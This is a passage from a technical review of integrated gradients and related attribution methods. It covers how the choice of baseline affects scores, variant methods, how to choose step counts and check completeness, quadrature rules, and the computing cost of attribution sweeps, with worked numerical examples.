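Each baseline puts the three methods in a different order. With a black baseline, Spectral scores more than twice as high as plain integrated gradients, but with a blurred one it is only 3% ahead. Switching from a black to a blurred baseline improves plain integrated gradients by more than three quarters as much as Spectral does with a black baseline. The table has no error bars, but Kim and colleagues also report zero-baseline scores for the same network in their main comparison, and those differ from the table's by about 0.003. The gaps between the top two methods under the mean and blurred baselines, 0.007 and 0.010, are larger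 than that, but not by much.

These figures also cast doubt on some comparisons between paths. In the main comparison, Blur Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a blurred image gradually sharpens, scores 0.3122 on ResNet18, against 0.1589 for plain integrated gradients from a black image. Plain integrated gradients from a blurred image scores 0.3036, so most of the advantage on this network may come from the starting image rather than the path. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments may have used different amounts of blur.

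Spectral's scores vary least across the three baselines, by 0.03 compared with 0.15 for plain integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the baseline, but they were testing their own method, on one network, and they compared only scores. Different maps can have similar scores. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the label, an attribution that ranks the left dog first can get the same DiffID as one that ranks the right dog first, even though their top pixels don't overlap. Rank correlations between the maps would have shown whether the maps were similar too.

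Earlier work gives some reason to worry that an explanation may depend on the baseline. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied how attributions respond to settings that users often leave at arbitrary values. They found that for many methods even a new random seed could change the explanation, and that this didn't show up in accuracy scores averaged over a dataset.

A test on medical data has the opposite weakness, because it compares rankings but averages away much of the detail. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression Detection*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to recognise depression from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, with 19 channels each. Five models, trained on different splits of the participants,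 had an average accuracy of 91%.

For integrated gradients, Šarčević and Frid planned to compare a zero baseline with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau over all the channels and with the Jaccard index for the top one, three and five. The Jaccard index divides the number of channels that two lists share by the number that appear in either. They plot the results without stating the values, and describe tau as "consistently high" in all five splits and the Jaccard scores as varying relatively little. They conclude that the dominant patterns were reasonably stable.

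The plot is weak evidence that the baseline doesn't matter. The methods section says the comparison is between zero and noise, but the results section says it is between zero and baselines specific to each subject, so it's unclear which comparison the plot shows. If it shows zero against noise, the two baselines were similar. Šarčević and Frid had standardised every channel, so zero was the average signal, and noise with the training mean is centred on the same value. In a linear model, averaging over many such noise baselines would therefore give the same scores as a zero baseline.

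They also averaged the absolute scores over time, then over each person's recordings, then over the splits. Taking absolute values removes the signs, and averaging cancels much of the random variation, so a stable ranking of 19 channels is weak evidence that an explanation for one patient is stable. Their preliminary attributions over time were unstable across splits and subjects.

The specific tau values in the study compare methods rather than baselines. Integrated gradients agreed closely with Grad-CAM (0.93) and with a method that shuffles one channel at a time (0.89). DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, agreed much less with the other methods (0.36 to 0.44). Šarčević and Frid attribute the gap to the methods' different assumptions, but the baselines also differed, because DeepSHAP used 40 training recordings as its baselines. Running expected gradients on the same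 40 recordings would have helped separate the effect of the method from the effect of the baselines.

Earlier work had already shown that zero is a risky default. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same. For example, the model $f(x) = x$ returns 3 at $x = 3$, and with a zero baseline the feature scores 3. If 10 is added to every input, the equivalent model is $g(z) = z - 10$. It also returns 3, at $z = 13$, but with a zero baseline the feature scores 13. Moving the baseline to 10 restores the score of 3. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found that the baseline can substantially change how well attributions discriminate between features in tabular data.

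Synthetic data allow a stricter test because the experimenter knows the right answer. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (*Best of both worlds*, 2021) adapted integrated gradients to score concepts, such as colour, inside a network. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones while the bars' colour varied independently. An older concept method gave colour significant scores in two of three layers, although colour was irrelevant to the task. Their adapted method, with a black baseline, did not give colour significant scores. A baseline fails this kind of test if it produces large scores for a feature known to be irrelevant, even if its results agree with those from other baselines.

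### Methods that try to reduce the dependence

Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed Guided Integrated Gradients in 2021. Like plain integrated gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the input, but the path is determined step by step. Each step changes only the features with the smallest gradients, 10% of them in Kim and colleagues' experiments. This is meant to avoid regions where steep, erratic gradients add noise to the map. In the table above, its scores vary about half as much across baselines as those of plain integrated gradients.

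The method can also make the dependence on the baseline worse. An example is the product model $x_1 x_2$ from the previous section, with input (3, 2) and one feature moved at a time. From the baseline (2, 0), the slope with respect to $x_1$ is 0, so the method first moves $x_1$ to 3 and gives it no credit. It then moves $x_2$ from 0 to 2 with a slope of 3, so $x_2$ gets all 6. From the baseline (0, 1), $x_2$ has the zero slope and moves first, so $x_1$ gets all 6. With the straight line, switching between these baselines also changed which feature got more credit, but both features got some credit each time.

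Spectral Integrated Gradients fixes the path before looking at the model. It applies a singular value decomposition to the difference between the input and the baseline, which splits each colour channel into simple patterns $u_i v_i^\top$ with sizes $\sigma_i$. In photographs the largest patterns usually hold broad shapes and the smallest hold fine texture and noise. The path brings in the large ones first:

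$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $\phi_i$ starts rising from 0 at $\alpha = (1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$ and reaches 1 after a further length $\omega$. Kim and colleagues set $\omega$, the overlap, to 0.4. The largest pattern then enters between $\alpha = 0$ and 0.4, a pattern half as large enters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the very smallest enter between 0.6 and 1. With an overlap of 1, all the patterns enter together and the path is the ordinary straight line.

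The baseline still determines both the patterns and the total that the scores must sum to, and Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline among the method's limitations. The method also requires choosing an overlap. On photographs of pets, again with ResNet18, the DiffID score was 0.5210 with an overlap of 0.4 but 0.3631 with 0.6, which is below the 0.3790 of plain integrated gradients. Scores were generally stable between 0.3 and 0.5, so the default is reasonable for photographs. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to plain integrated gradients only when the overlap was large.

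Another response is to keep several baselines but trust some more than others. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, start from expected gradients and give each baseline a weight. They compute integrated gradients from a baseline, mask the highest-scoring pixels, and find how many they must mask to halve the model's output. The fewer pixels it takes, the higher the weight. If one baseline needs 1,000 pixels and another needs 4,000, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A binary search finds the number quickly, provided that the output falls steadily as the mask grows. (The printed pseudocode has the two branches of this search swapped, so anyone reimplementing it should check the direction.)

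Tran and colleagues compared this weighting with equal weights on six image classifiers, using five to ten baselines per photograph. The area under the deletion curve fell on all six, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet50. That result is partly circular, because the weights are larger for baselines whose top pixels lower the output quickly when masked, and the deletion curve measures almost the same thing. The overlap between the top pixels and the labelled object also improved, by 7% to 17% based on the reported averages. This evidence is more independent, but it measures whether the attribution covers the object, and the model doesn't always rely on the object.

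The user still has to choose the candidate baselines, the value that masks a pixel, and the threshold of one half. The weights also change from input to input, so two photographs get different mixtures of the same candidates. This would be a drawback for patients, because one patient's scores might be based mostly on a comparison with young people and another's on a comparison with old people.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average over baselines that lie on the line between a starting baseline and the input. They prove that this is the same as computing integrated gradients once, with a weight on each slope. If the baselines are spread evenly along the line, the weight is simply $\alpha$:

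$$\mathrm{PS}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Slopes therefore get little weight near the starting baseline and almost full weight near the input. If the gradients contain independent random noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this on three functions of three variables, using noise they added, and got variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339.

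For a linear function, the weighting cuts the variance to a third but raises the error relative to the score by about 15%. The slope is constant and the average of $\alpha$ is 1/2, so the weighting halves every score, while the typical error falls only to 58% of its former size. The weighting also brings back some of the saturation problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve. For the clipped function from the start, with input 2 and baseline 0, this method gives the feature a score of 0.25 instead of 1.

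The scores now sum to the model's output minus its average output along the line, so ordinary completeness no longer holds. The user still chooses the starting baseline, and the experiments didn't vary it. They show that the method reduces noise in absolute terms, but not whether the scores depend on the baseline.

*FRInGe* (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients; Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) goes furthest towards removing the baseline. The user chooses a reference prediction instead of a reference input. Martino and Tschiatschek use the uniform prediction, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. Starting from the model's prediction for the input, the method computes a series of target predictions that ends at the uniform one. It represents each prediction as a point on a sphere by taking the square roots of the probabilities, and follows the shortest arc between the start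 and end points. With two classes, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28). At each stage, the method changes the image slightly to bring the model's prediction closer to the next target, and adds up the gradients along the way. The final image serves as the baseline.

Many images could produce a nearly uniform prediction, so the method's other settings, especially smoothing, determine which one it finds. In an example without smoothing, the prediction changed a lot while the image looked almost the same, and both the changes to the image and the final attribution were speckled. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore penalise rough images and rough changes, and tune the settings separately for each network. Their tuning score was most sensitive to the amount of smoothing and to a limit on how much the image can change in one step.

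The final image may also not be neutral. On ResNet-50, even without the cap, the final predictions were on average about as far from uniform as an even split among 88 of the 1,000 classes. The cap generally moved them further from uniform. With the cap, the scores on ResNet-50 also missed their required sum by 42% on average, compared with 1% on ResNet-18. A user who reads such an attribution as a comparison with "no preference" would be wrong about the baseline, and possibly about the scores when they miss their required sum.

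FRInGe had a higher average than all ten comparison methods on five of six networks in a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in confidence. In a test with 64 images per network, its attributions were steadier than those of integrated gradients under small changes to the input on only two of the six. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that a user could choose another reference, such as a tie between two particular classes. This lets the user ask a more specific question, but choosing a baseline then means choosing which prediction to use as the reference.

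All five methods therefore leave the user with a choice. FRInGe changes that choice the most, by replacing the reference image with a reference prediction, which may well be easier to justify for a classifier. The other four methods need the sensitivity test as much as plain integrated gradients does.

### When explanations disagree

Scores from different baselines can disagree without either being wrong, most commonly because the baselines set up different comparisons. In the shop example, refunds score −1 against a month with no business, because the shop paid one refund instead of none, and +1 against the promotional month, because it paid one instead of two. Both scores are right, and the user should report each with the comparison it is based on.

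If the baselines seem to fit the same question, the model may combine features in a way that makes their individual shares ambiguous. One extra attribution can help to tell. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two baselines, and compute the attribution of $b$ measured from $a$. In a model that only adds up a separate function of each feature, $F(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, integrated gradients gives feature $i$ the score $f_i(x_i) - f_i(a_i)$. It follows that

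$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, a) = \mathrm{IG}_i(x, b) + \mathrm{IG}_i(b, a)$$

This holds even if the separate functions are curved. When the two sides differ by more than numerical error, the model must be combining features somewhere between these three points.

For the shop, let $a$ be no business and $b$ the first promotional month. Measured from $a$, the scores of $b$ are 2 for units, 0 for price, 1 for gift cards and −2 for refunds. Adding them to the scores in the promotion column gives 4, 5, 4 and −1, while the no-business column has 6, 3, 4 and −1. Gift cards and refunds match, so the change of question accounts for the whole difference between their scores in the two columns. The no-business score is 2 higher than the sum for units and 2 lower for price, because the model multiplies units by price.

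A user can then report one score for units and price together, which is 9 against the no-business baseline and 7 against the promotion baseline. Grouping the two features removes the ambiguity because their sum satisfies the equation. For photographs, a user can similarly report scores for regions rather than pixels. If the mismatches are large and spread over most of the features, grouping won't help, and the user should give a range of ranks for each feature instead of a single ranking.

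The same calculation can also reveal numerical error. Completeness requires the scores on both sides of the equation to sum to $F(x) - F(a)$, so the mismatches should cancel, as 2 and −2 do here. If they don't, at least one of the three attributions is inaccurate, and the user needs to recompute the attributions with more steps before drawing any conclusion about the baseline. Errors in individual features can cancel in the total, so the user should try doubling the number of steps even when the mismatches sum to zero. If the mismatches shrink, numerical error caused part of them.

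## Setting the number of steps and samples

The simplest way to approximate the integral with $m$ steps is to cut the line from the baseline to the input into $m$ equal stretches and use the gradient at the far end of each, which is called a right-endpoint sum:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the product model $x_1 x_2$ with input (3, 2) and baseline (0, 0), both true scores are 3. Ten steps give 3.3 for each, because both slopes grow along the line and each step uses the slope at its far end, where it is steepest. A hundred steps give 3.03, so ten times the computing cuts the error to a tenth.

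### The completeness-gap check

Completeness supplies the correct total in advance, so a user can check the sum without knowing any individual score:

1. Compute the attribution with some number of steps, such as 50.
2. Run the model on the input and on the baseline, and subtract the two outputs.
3. Add up the scores. The distance between this sum and the difference in output is the completeness gap.
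4. If the gap is too large, double the number of steps and start again.

In the product example, ten steps give a total of 6.6 instead of 6, a gap of 10%. Twenty steps reduce the gap to 5%.

The usual threshold is 5% of the difference in output, a rule that *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) traces to the original 2017 paper. It is reasonable for finding the few most important features, but loose for the rest. For the patient whose risk was 0.20 above the baseline's, 5% is 0.01, a third the size of blood pressure's score of −0.03. A threshold of 1% is safer if small scores or their signs matter. Percentages are also unreliable when the input and the baseline have nearly the same output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output instead, which avoids dividing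 by a number close to zero.

Even the 5% rule can require more than 128 steps. Swain and Singhi measured the gap for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. It averaged 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128.

A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but doesn't show that each score is right, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the model $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + 1.2\,x_3$ with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros has true scores of 1, −1 and 1.2, so $x_3$ contributes most. Four right-endpoint steps give 1.25, −1.25 and 1.2. The gap is zero, but $x_1$ wrongly ranks first. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that the gap equals the integration error of the summed scores, so errors that cancel in the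 sum don't affect it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error in integrated gradients that comes from using too few steps. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each one. Their algorithm finds every point where the line from baseline to input crosses from one piece to the next. Multiplying the gradient in each piece by the length of the line inside it, then adding the results, gives the exact integral. On three image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, they used enough steps to approximately satisfy the completeness check, as the 2017 paper recommends, and compared the resulting scores with the exact ones. The average errors were 24%, 25% and 45%. These networks were small, and the percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but this is the most direct evidence that the completeness check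 alone is too weak.

The remedy is to also compare individual scores at $m$ and $2m$ steps. In the three-feature example, going from four steps to eight changes the first score from 1.25 to 1.125, and $x_3$ again has the highest score. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies a similar test to scores for paths through a network, using 1,012 images of the digit 3 and a black baseline. The gap was below 1% of the output difference at 8 steps, the smallest number tried. The paper also compared individual scores with their values at 512 steps and tracked the overlap among the top paths. At 64 steps, this overlap exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

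### The baseline changes the steps needed

The clipped function, which equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, shows how a baseline can make the integral harder to compute. At $x = 2$, the true score is 1 from a baseline of 0 and also from a baseline of −8. The table gives the right-endpoint sums, with the slope counted as 0 at the two corners:

| Steps | Score from baseline 0 | Score from baseline −8 |
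|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 250 | 0.992 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

The function rises only over a stretch of length 1. That stretch is half the line from a baseline of 0 and contains 24 of the 50 steps, but it is a tenth of the line from a baseline of −8 and contains four. The line from −8 is five times as long, so it needs five times as many steps for the same accuracy, or 250 instead of 50 for a score of 0.96.

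The baseline of −8 also shows why the doubling test can't replace the completeness check. Five steps and ten steps both give a score of 0, because every step misses the rising stretch. A user who compared only the two attributions would conclude that the calculation had converged, even though the completeness gap is 100% in both cases.

A step count that works for one baseline may fail for another. *XU-RS* (2026), a study that attributes a language model's uncertainty to its prompt, used 512 steps for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, 28% of the number needed to run every baseline at 2,048 steps. The saving is less certain than it looks because the count excludes the trial runs, and the study never ran every baseline at 2,048 steps to compare accuracy.

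### Sampling baselines as well as steps

Expected gradients needs more gradients than integrated gradients because it draws both the baseline and the position on the line at random. The error of an average over independent random draws falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Kamalov and colleagues note that for smooth models, the error of an evenly spaced sum falls faster, in proportion to the number of steps. In their test on a smooth function of three variables, the evenly spaced sum was orders of magnitude more accurate than random sampling with the same number of gradients.

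For the clipped function at $x = 2$ with a single baseline of 0, using 500 evenly spaced steps gives a score that is off by 0.004. Drawing 500 positions at random instead gives a typical error of about 0.045, more than ten times as large.

This doesn't mean that a user should spend all the gradients on one baseline when the question is about a group. Suppose half the records in the data have $x = 0$ and the other half have $x = 1$. The score of the input is 1 from the baseline 0 and 0 from the baseline 1, so the correct expected gradients score is 0.5. A user who can afford 500 gradients could spend them in three ways:

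| How the 500 gradients are spent | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One random baseline, 500 steps | 0.50 |
| Ten random baselines, 50 steps each | 0.15 |
| 500 random baselines, one random position each | 0.04 |

With one baseline, the software computes either 1 or 0 almost exactly, and both are far from 0.5. The completeness gap for that baseline is tiny, so the check does not reveal the error. Ten baselines reduce the error, but a draw of ten can easily contain seven of one kind and three of the other. The 500 single draws measure each line very crudely but still come closest, because they represent the data best.

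The same comparison works for other models. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the exact scores between baselines, and $V_p$ the average variance of the individual terms along one line. The squared error is then roughly

$$\frac{V_b}{10}\ \text{ for ten baselines at 50 steps,}\qquad \frac{V_b + V_p}{500}\ \text{ for 500 single draws}$$

In the example, $V_b$ is 0.25 and $V_p$ is 0.5. Ten baselines at 50 steps would be better only if $V_p$ were more than 49 times $V_b$, so the baselines would have to give almost identical scores. Several draws of the same kind of noise might do so, but a varied set of patients probably wouldn't.

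If the group is small enough to list, the user should run every baseline in it instead of drawing at random. Running both baselines in the example for 250 steps each gives 0.496, an error of 0.004. Matching that error with single draws would take about 50,000 gradients. Likewise, a clinic that wants to compare a patient with ten particular healthy people should run all ten as baselines.

With expected gradients, the completeness check can miss errors. If the software subtracts the average output over only the baselines it drew, rather than over the whole background set, the check misses the error from an unrepresentative draw. The gap is also random, so it can be small by chance. Independent draws make it possible to estimate the standard error of each feature's score, which is the standard deviation of the feature's terms divided by the square root of the number of draws. If two features'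 scores differ by less than about two standard errors, their order could change with a different seed.

### Ways to need fewer steps

The improvement that takes the least computation is a better summation rule, which needs no change to the model. The midpoint rule uses the gradient in the middle of each step. For the product model, a single midpoint step gives exactly 3 and 3, while ten steps with right endpoints gave 3.3 and 3.3. The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. If the gradient changes smoothly, doubling the number of steps cuts the error of either rule to about a quarter, compared with about a half for endpoint sums.

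The functions computed by ReLU networks have corners, so the gains are smaller. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the steps needed to get within 5% of the exact scores. On their three networks, left-endpoint sums took an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps, and the trapezoid rule took 92, 92 and 223. The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, and for some images in every network the trapezoid rule was less accurate than the endpoint sums. They also found that a small change in the number of steps could greatly change the accuracy, as when five steps were very accurate but four and six were poor. The same happens with the clipped function, where 50 midpoints from the baseline −8 give exactly 1 but 52 give 0.96.

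Gauss–Legendre quadrature sets the positions and weights of the steps so that $m$ of them integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. Two steps, at about 0.21 and 0.79 of the way along the line, are enough for a cubic. The rule works best when the slope is smooth, and it can still miss a short rise. With five steps, the clipped function still scores 0 from the baseline −8.

Feng and colleagues designed a graph neural network to suit the rule. It makes predictions about networks of connected nodes, such as molecules, and uses only polynomial operations. Each block contains a squared term and can double the degree, so four blocks give an output of degree at most 16 and slopes of degree at most 15. Eight Gauss–Legendre steps then compute the integral exactly from any baseline. In the experiments, the gap at eight steps was only rounding error, whereas the ordinary integrated gradients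 used for comparison took 50 steps. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a standard network on four of five datasets and was slightly higher on the fifth, though on three of them the polynomial network trained for two to eight times as many epochs. The guarantee applies to the raw class score and does not hold for models with ReLU, softmax or batch normalisation. The number of steps it requires also doubles with each added block, so ten blocks would need 512.

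Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and put the steps where the output changes. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, averaged the output along the line over 100 ImageNet photographs. The average was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. With evenly spaced steps, much of the computation goes to the flat parts.

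In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) first run the model forward at the boundaries of a few equal intervals. They then divide the steps among the intervals in proportion to the square root of the change in output, so an interval with 16 times the change gets four times the steps. Dividing them in direct proportion to the change left the flatter intervals with almost none. For the clipped function with baseline −8 and five intervals, all the change is in the last interval, from 0 to 2. Putting fifty steps there gives an attribution of 0.96, compared with 0.8 when they are spaced evenly along the whole path, but this requires six extra forward passes.

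On InceptionV3, the method reached a gap of 0.02 with 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing, and a gap of 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. Using more than eight intervals widened the gap because some intervals then got too few steps. The method also shares a weakness with the completeness check, since both use only the total output. If two features push the output in opposite directions over an interval, the output barely changes, so the interval gets few steps even though both features accumulate score there.

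Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, instead estimates how fast the individual gradients change at each position, averaged over all pixels and 200 photographs, then picks the positions that minimise a bound on the error. The user does this once per model and reuses the positions for every image. For InceptionV3 and straight-line integrated gradients, the gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way along, where the image becomes bright enough to recognise. The method lowered the average gap from 71% to 40% with 16 steps, but made almost no difference with 128 (6.6% against 6.5%). Swain and Singhi report a fourfold saving for Blur Integrated Gradients, where 16 chosen steps matched 64 evenly spaced ones. For the straight line, the saving was a little under twofold at low step counts.

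The largest saving comes from networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that for these networks a single forward and backward pass gives integrated gradients from a zero baseline exactly. If every layer only multiplies, pools or applies ReLU, then scaling the input scales the output by the same amount:

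$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x) \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and cancelling $\alpha$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ is the same as the gradient at $x$. The slope is therefore constant along the whole line from zero, and its average is just its value at the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is input times gradient, which normally fails when a network saturates. A network without biases can't saturate along this line, because its output is proportional to $\alpha$. The clipped function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, levels off because of the −1, which is a bias.

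Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for a variant of ResNet-50. Input times gradient differed from integrated gradients by 79% to 98% in the ordinary networks, but by at most 1.2% in those without biases. The researchers attributed this remaining difference to the numerical approximation of integrated gradients. In the networks without biases, one pass of input times gradient so replaced the roughly 128 steps that integrated gradients had needed to converge.

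However, the baseline has to be zero, the output has to be the raw class score, and the network can't contain transformer attention layers, which break the scaling rule. The user also has to train the network without biases, since the attribution explains that network and not an existing one. The method is therefore most useful when attributions are part of training. In a test of that kind on health survey data, expected gradients needed about 32 draws per example to match the method, and slightly outperformed it with more.

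A milder change to the model is to replace ReLU with softplus, its smooth counterpart. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) proves, for a one-layer network only, that more smoothing reduces the number of steps needed. Smoothing also changes the model's outputs slightly.

### Step counts in use, and signs that they are too low

Seldon's example code uses 50 steps with the Gauss–Legendre rule, and the Alibi library also offers left, right, midpoint and trapezoid sums. For image classifiers, Myana and colleagues describe 200 steps from a black baseline as standard practice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 steps.

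Language models can need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. The Qwen model converged more slowly and less regularly, so the study used 1,000 steps for it.

Some models need far fewer steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains the forecasts of a graph-based weather model, using the average climate as the baseline. In a case study of Hurricane Laura, four steps recovered 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature. The gap at four steps still varied a lot between forecasts, so the paper recommends eight for users with a graphics processor. Average weather is presumably much closer to real weather than a black image is to a photograph, which may partly explain why this model needs fewer steps.

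No default is safe for every model, so 50 steps is best treated as a first attempt. The number is too low if any of these happens on a sample of typical inputs:

- The completeness gap is above 5%, or above 1% when small scores matter.
- The top features change order, or scores of any size change sign, when the number of steps doubles.
- Left-endpoint and right-endpoint sums with the same number of steps give clearly different scores.
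- For expected gradients, a new random seed changes the ranking.

If the gap hardly shrinks as the steps increase, the cause is usually something other than too few steps. In Swain and Singhi's measurements, the average gap of Guided Integrated Gradients fell only from 79% with 16 steps to 61% with 128, probably because the method's path depends on the number of steps. With plain integrated gradients, the user should check that the scores and the two outputs refer to the same quantity, since mixing probabilities with raw class scores leaves a gap that adding steps won't close.

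A linear model is a good test of the code, because its slope is constant and even one step should give a gap of zero. Bhat and Raychowdhury's printed formula would fail this test because it adds up $m + 1$ gradients but divides by $m$, which makes every score for a linear model 2% too large at 50 steps.

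## What each method costs and what a sweep adds up to

Fifty steps take little computing for one photograph. A sweep runs many methods over many models and inputs, so it repeats that work thousands of times and then needs more computing to score the results. The best unit for measuring this computing is the number of passes through the model, because it depends on the method and its settings, while a time in seconds also depends on the computer and the code.

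### Passes per explanation

When the user only needs the gradient with respect to the input, the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so methods that only run the model forward need roughly half as much arithmetic per evaluation as those that also compute gradients. The counts below largely follow Sarpong and Commey's list of computing requirements. VarGrad is similar to SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the input instead of their average, and Score-CAM is a version of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients.

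| Method | Passes for one explanation | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, input times gradient, Grad-CAM, LRP | One forward and backward | Nothing |
| DeepLIFT | The same, plus the baseline | Nothing |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | One forward and backward per noisy copy | Noisy copies |
| Integrated gradients | One forward and backward per step | Steps |
| Expected gradients | One forward and backward per draw | Draws |
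| Occlusion | One forward per patch position | Patch positions |
| RISE | One forward per mask | Masks |
| LIME | One forward per altered copy, plus a small regression | Altered copies |
| Score-CAM | One forward per channel of the chosen layer | Channels |
| Exact Shapley values | One forward per subset of features | Doubles with each feature |

For expected gradients, Sarpong and Commey give a higher count, the number of steps times the number of samples. That is the count if you run the whole line for every baseline, so 500 baselines at 50 steps each take 25,000 gradients instead of 500.

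Combining methods multiplies their gradient counts too. SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients computes a full attribution for every noisy copy, so 50 copies with 200 steps each need 10,000 gradients for a single map. When Myana and colleagues tested such combinations, they kept to 200 gradients by using ten copies with 20 steps each, far fewer steps than they gave the plain methods.

Halving the distance the patch moves each time roughly quadruples the computation occlusion requires. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16-pixel patch has 14 × 14 = 196 positions if it moves 16 pixels at a time, 729 if it moves 8, and 2,809 if it moves 4.

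The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows much faster. A table with 20 columns has 1,048,576 subsets of features, and each additional column doubles that number. Filling in absent features from 100 background records instead of a single baseline multiplies the number of forward passes by 100. Most software therefore samples subsets. Decision trees are an exception, because TreeSHAP computes exact values in time proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ their depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, $TLD^2$ is 80,000.

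### Why batching matters

Two methods with the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it applies the same operation to many inputs at once, and a single photograph may leave much of it idle. The points in integrated gradients all lie on a straight line known in advance, so software can use that idle capacity by running 50 of them in one batch.

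Blur Integrated Gradients can batch its steps but has to blur the photograph again for each one. Guided Integrated Gradients can't batch its steps for a single photograph, because each point on its path depends on the gradient at the previous point. Myana and colleagues measured the difference in running time on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet101 classifier and an A100 GPU. The last two columns multiply the measured times by 200 steps and by 8,000 maps.

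| Method | Time per step (ms) | One map, 200 steps | 8,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.6 | 0.3 s | 42 minutes |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 9.4 | 1.9 s | 4.2 hours |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 31.7 | 6.3 s | 14.1 hours |

Guided Integrated Gradients takes 20 times as long as the straight-line method for the same number of steps. Myana and colleagues call it fundamentally more expensive regardless of hardware, which is true for a single explanation. But a sweep explains many photographs, so software could take the first step for 64 of them together, then the second step, and so on. This should recover much of the lost time, although the method would still have to sort the gradients at every step.

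Each extra input in a batch takes up memory, which limits the batch size. Once the GPU is fully busy, a larger batch doesn't save time, and doubling the steps doubles the time. Large models reach that point at smaller batch sizes, so a speed-up measured on a small image classifier may not carry over to a language model.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) has the most complete recent set of running times for images. The benchmark compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. One classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The other seven were vision transformers or hybrids, which use attention to exchange information between parts of the image.

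Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers, and AttnLRP, which extends LRP to attention, work only on the original transformer design, so they ran on one network. The other 11 methods ran on all eight networks, producing 8,000 maps per method. The table gives the average time per map multiplied by the number of maps. Its last column adds a stability test, which recomputes the attribution for three slightly altered copies of each photograph and so quadruples the total time.

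| Method | Time per map (ms) | All maps | With the stability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | 2.8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Input times gradient | 22.1 | 2.9 minutes | 12 minutes |
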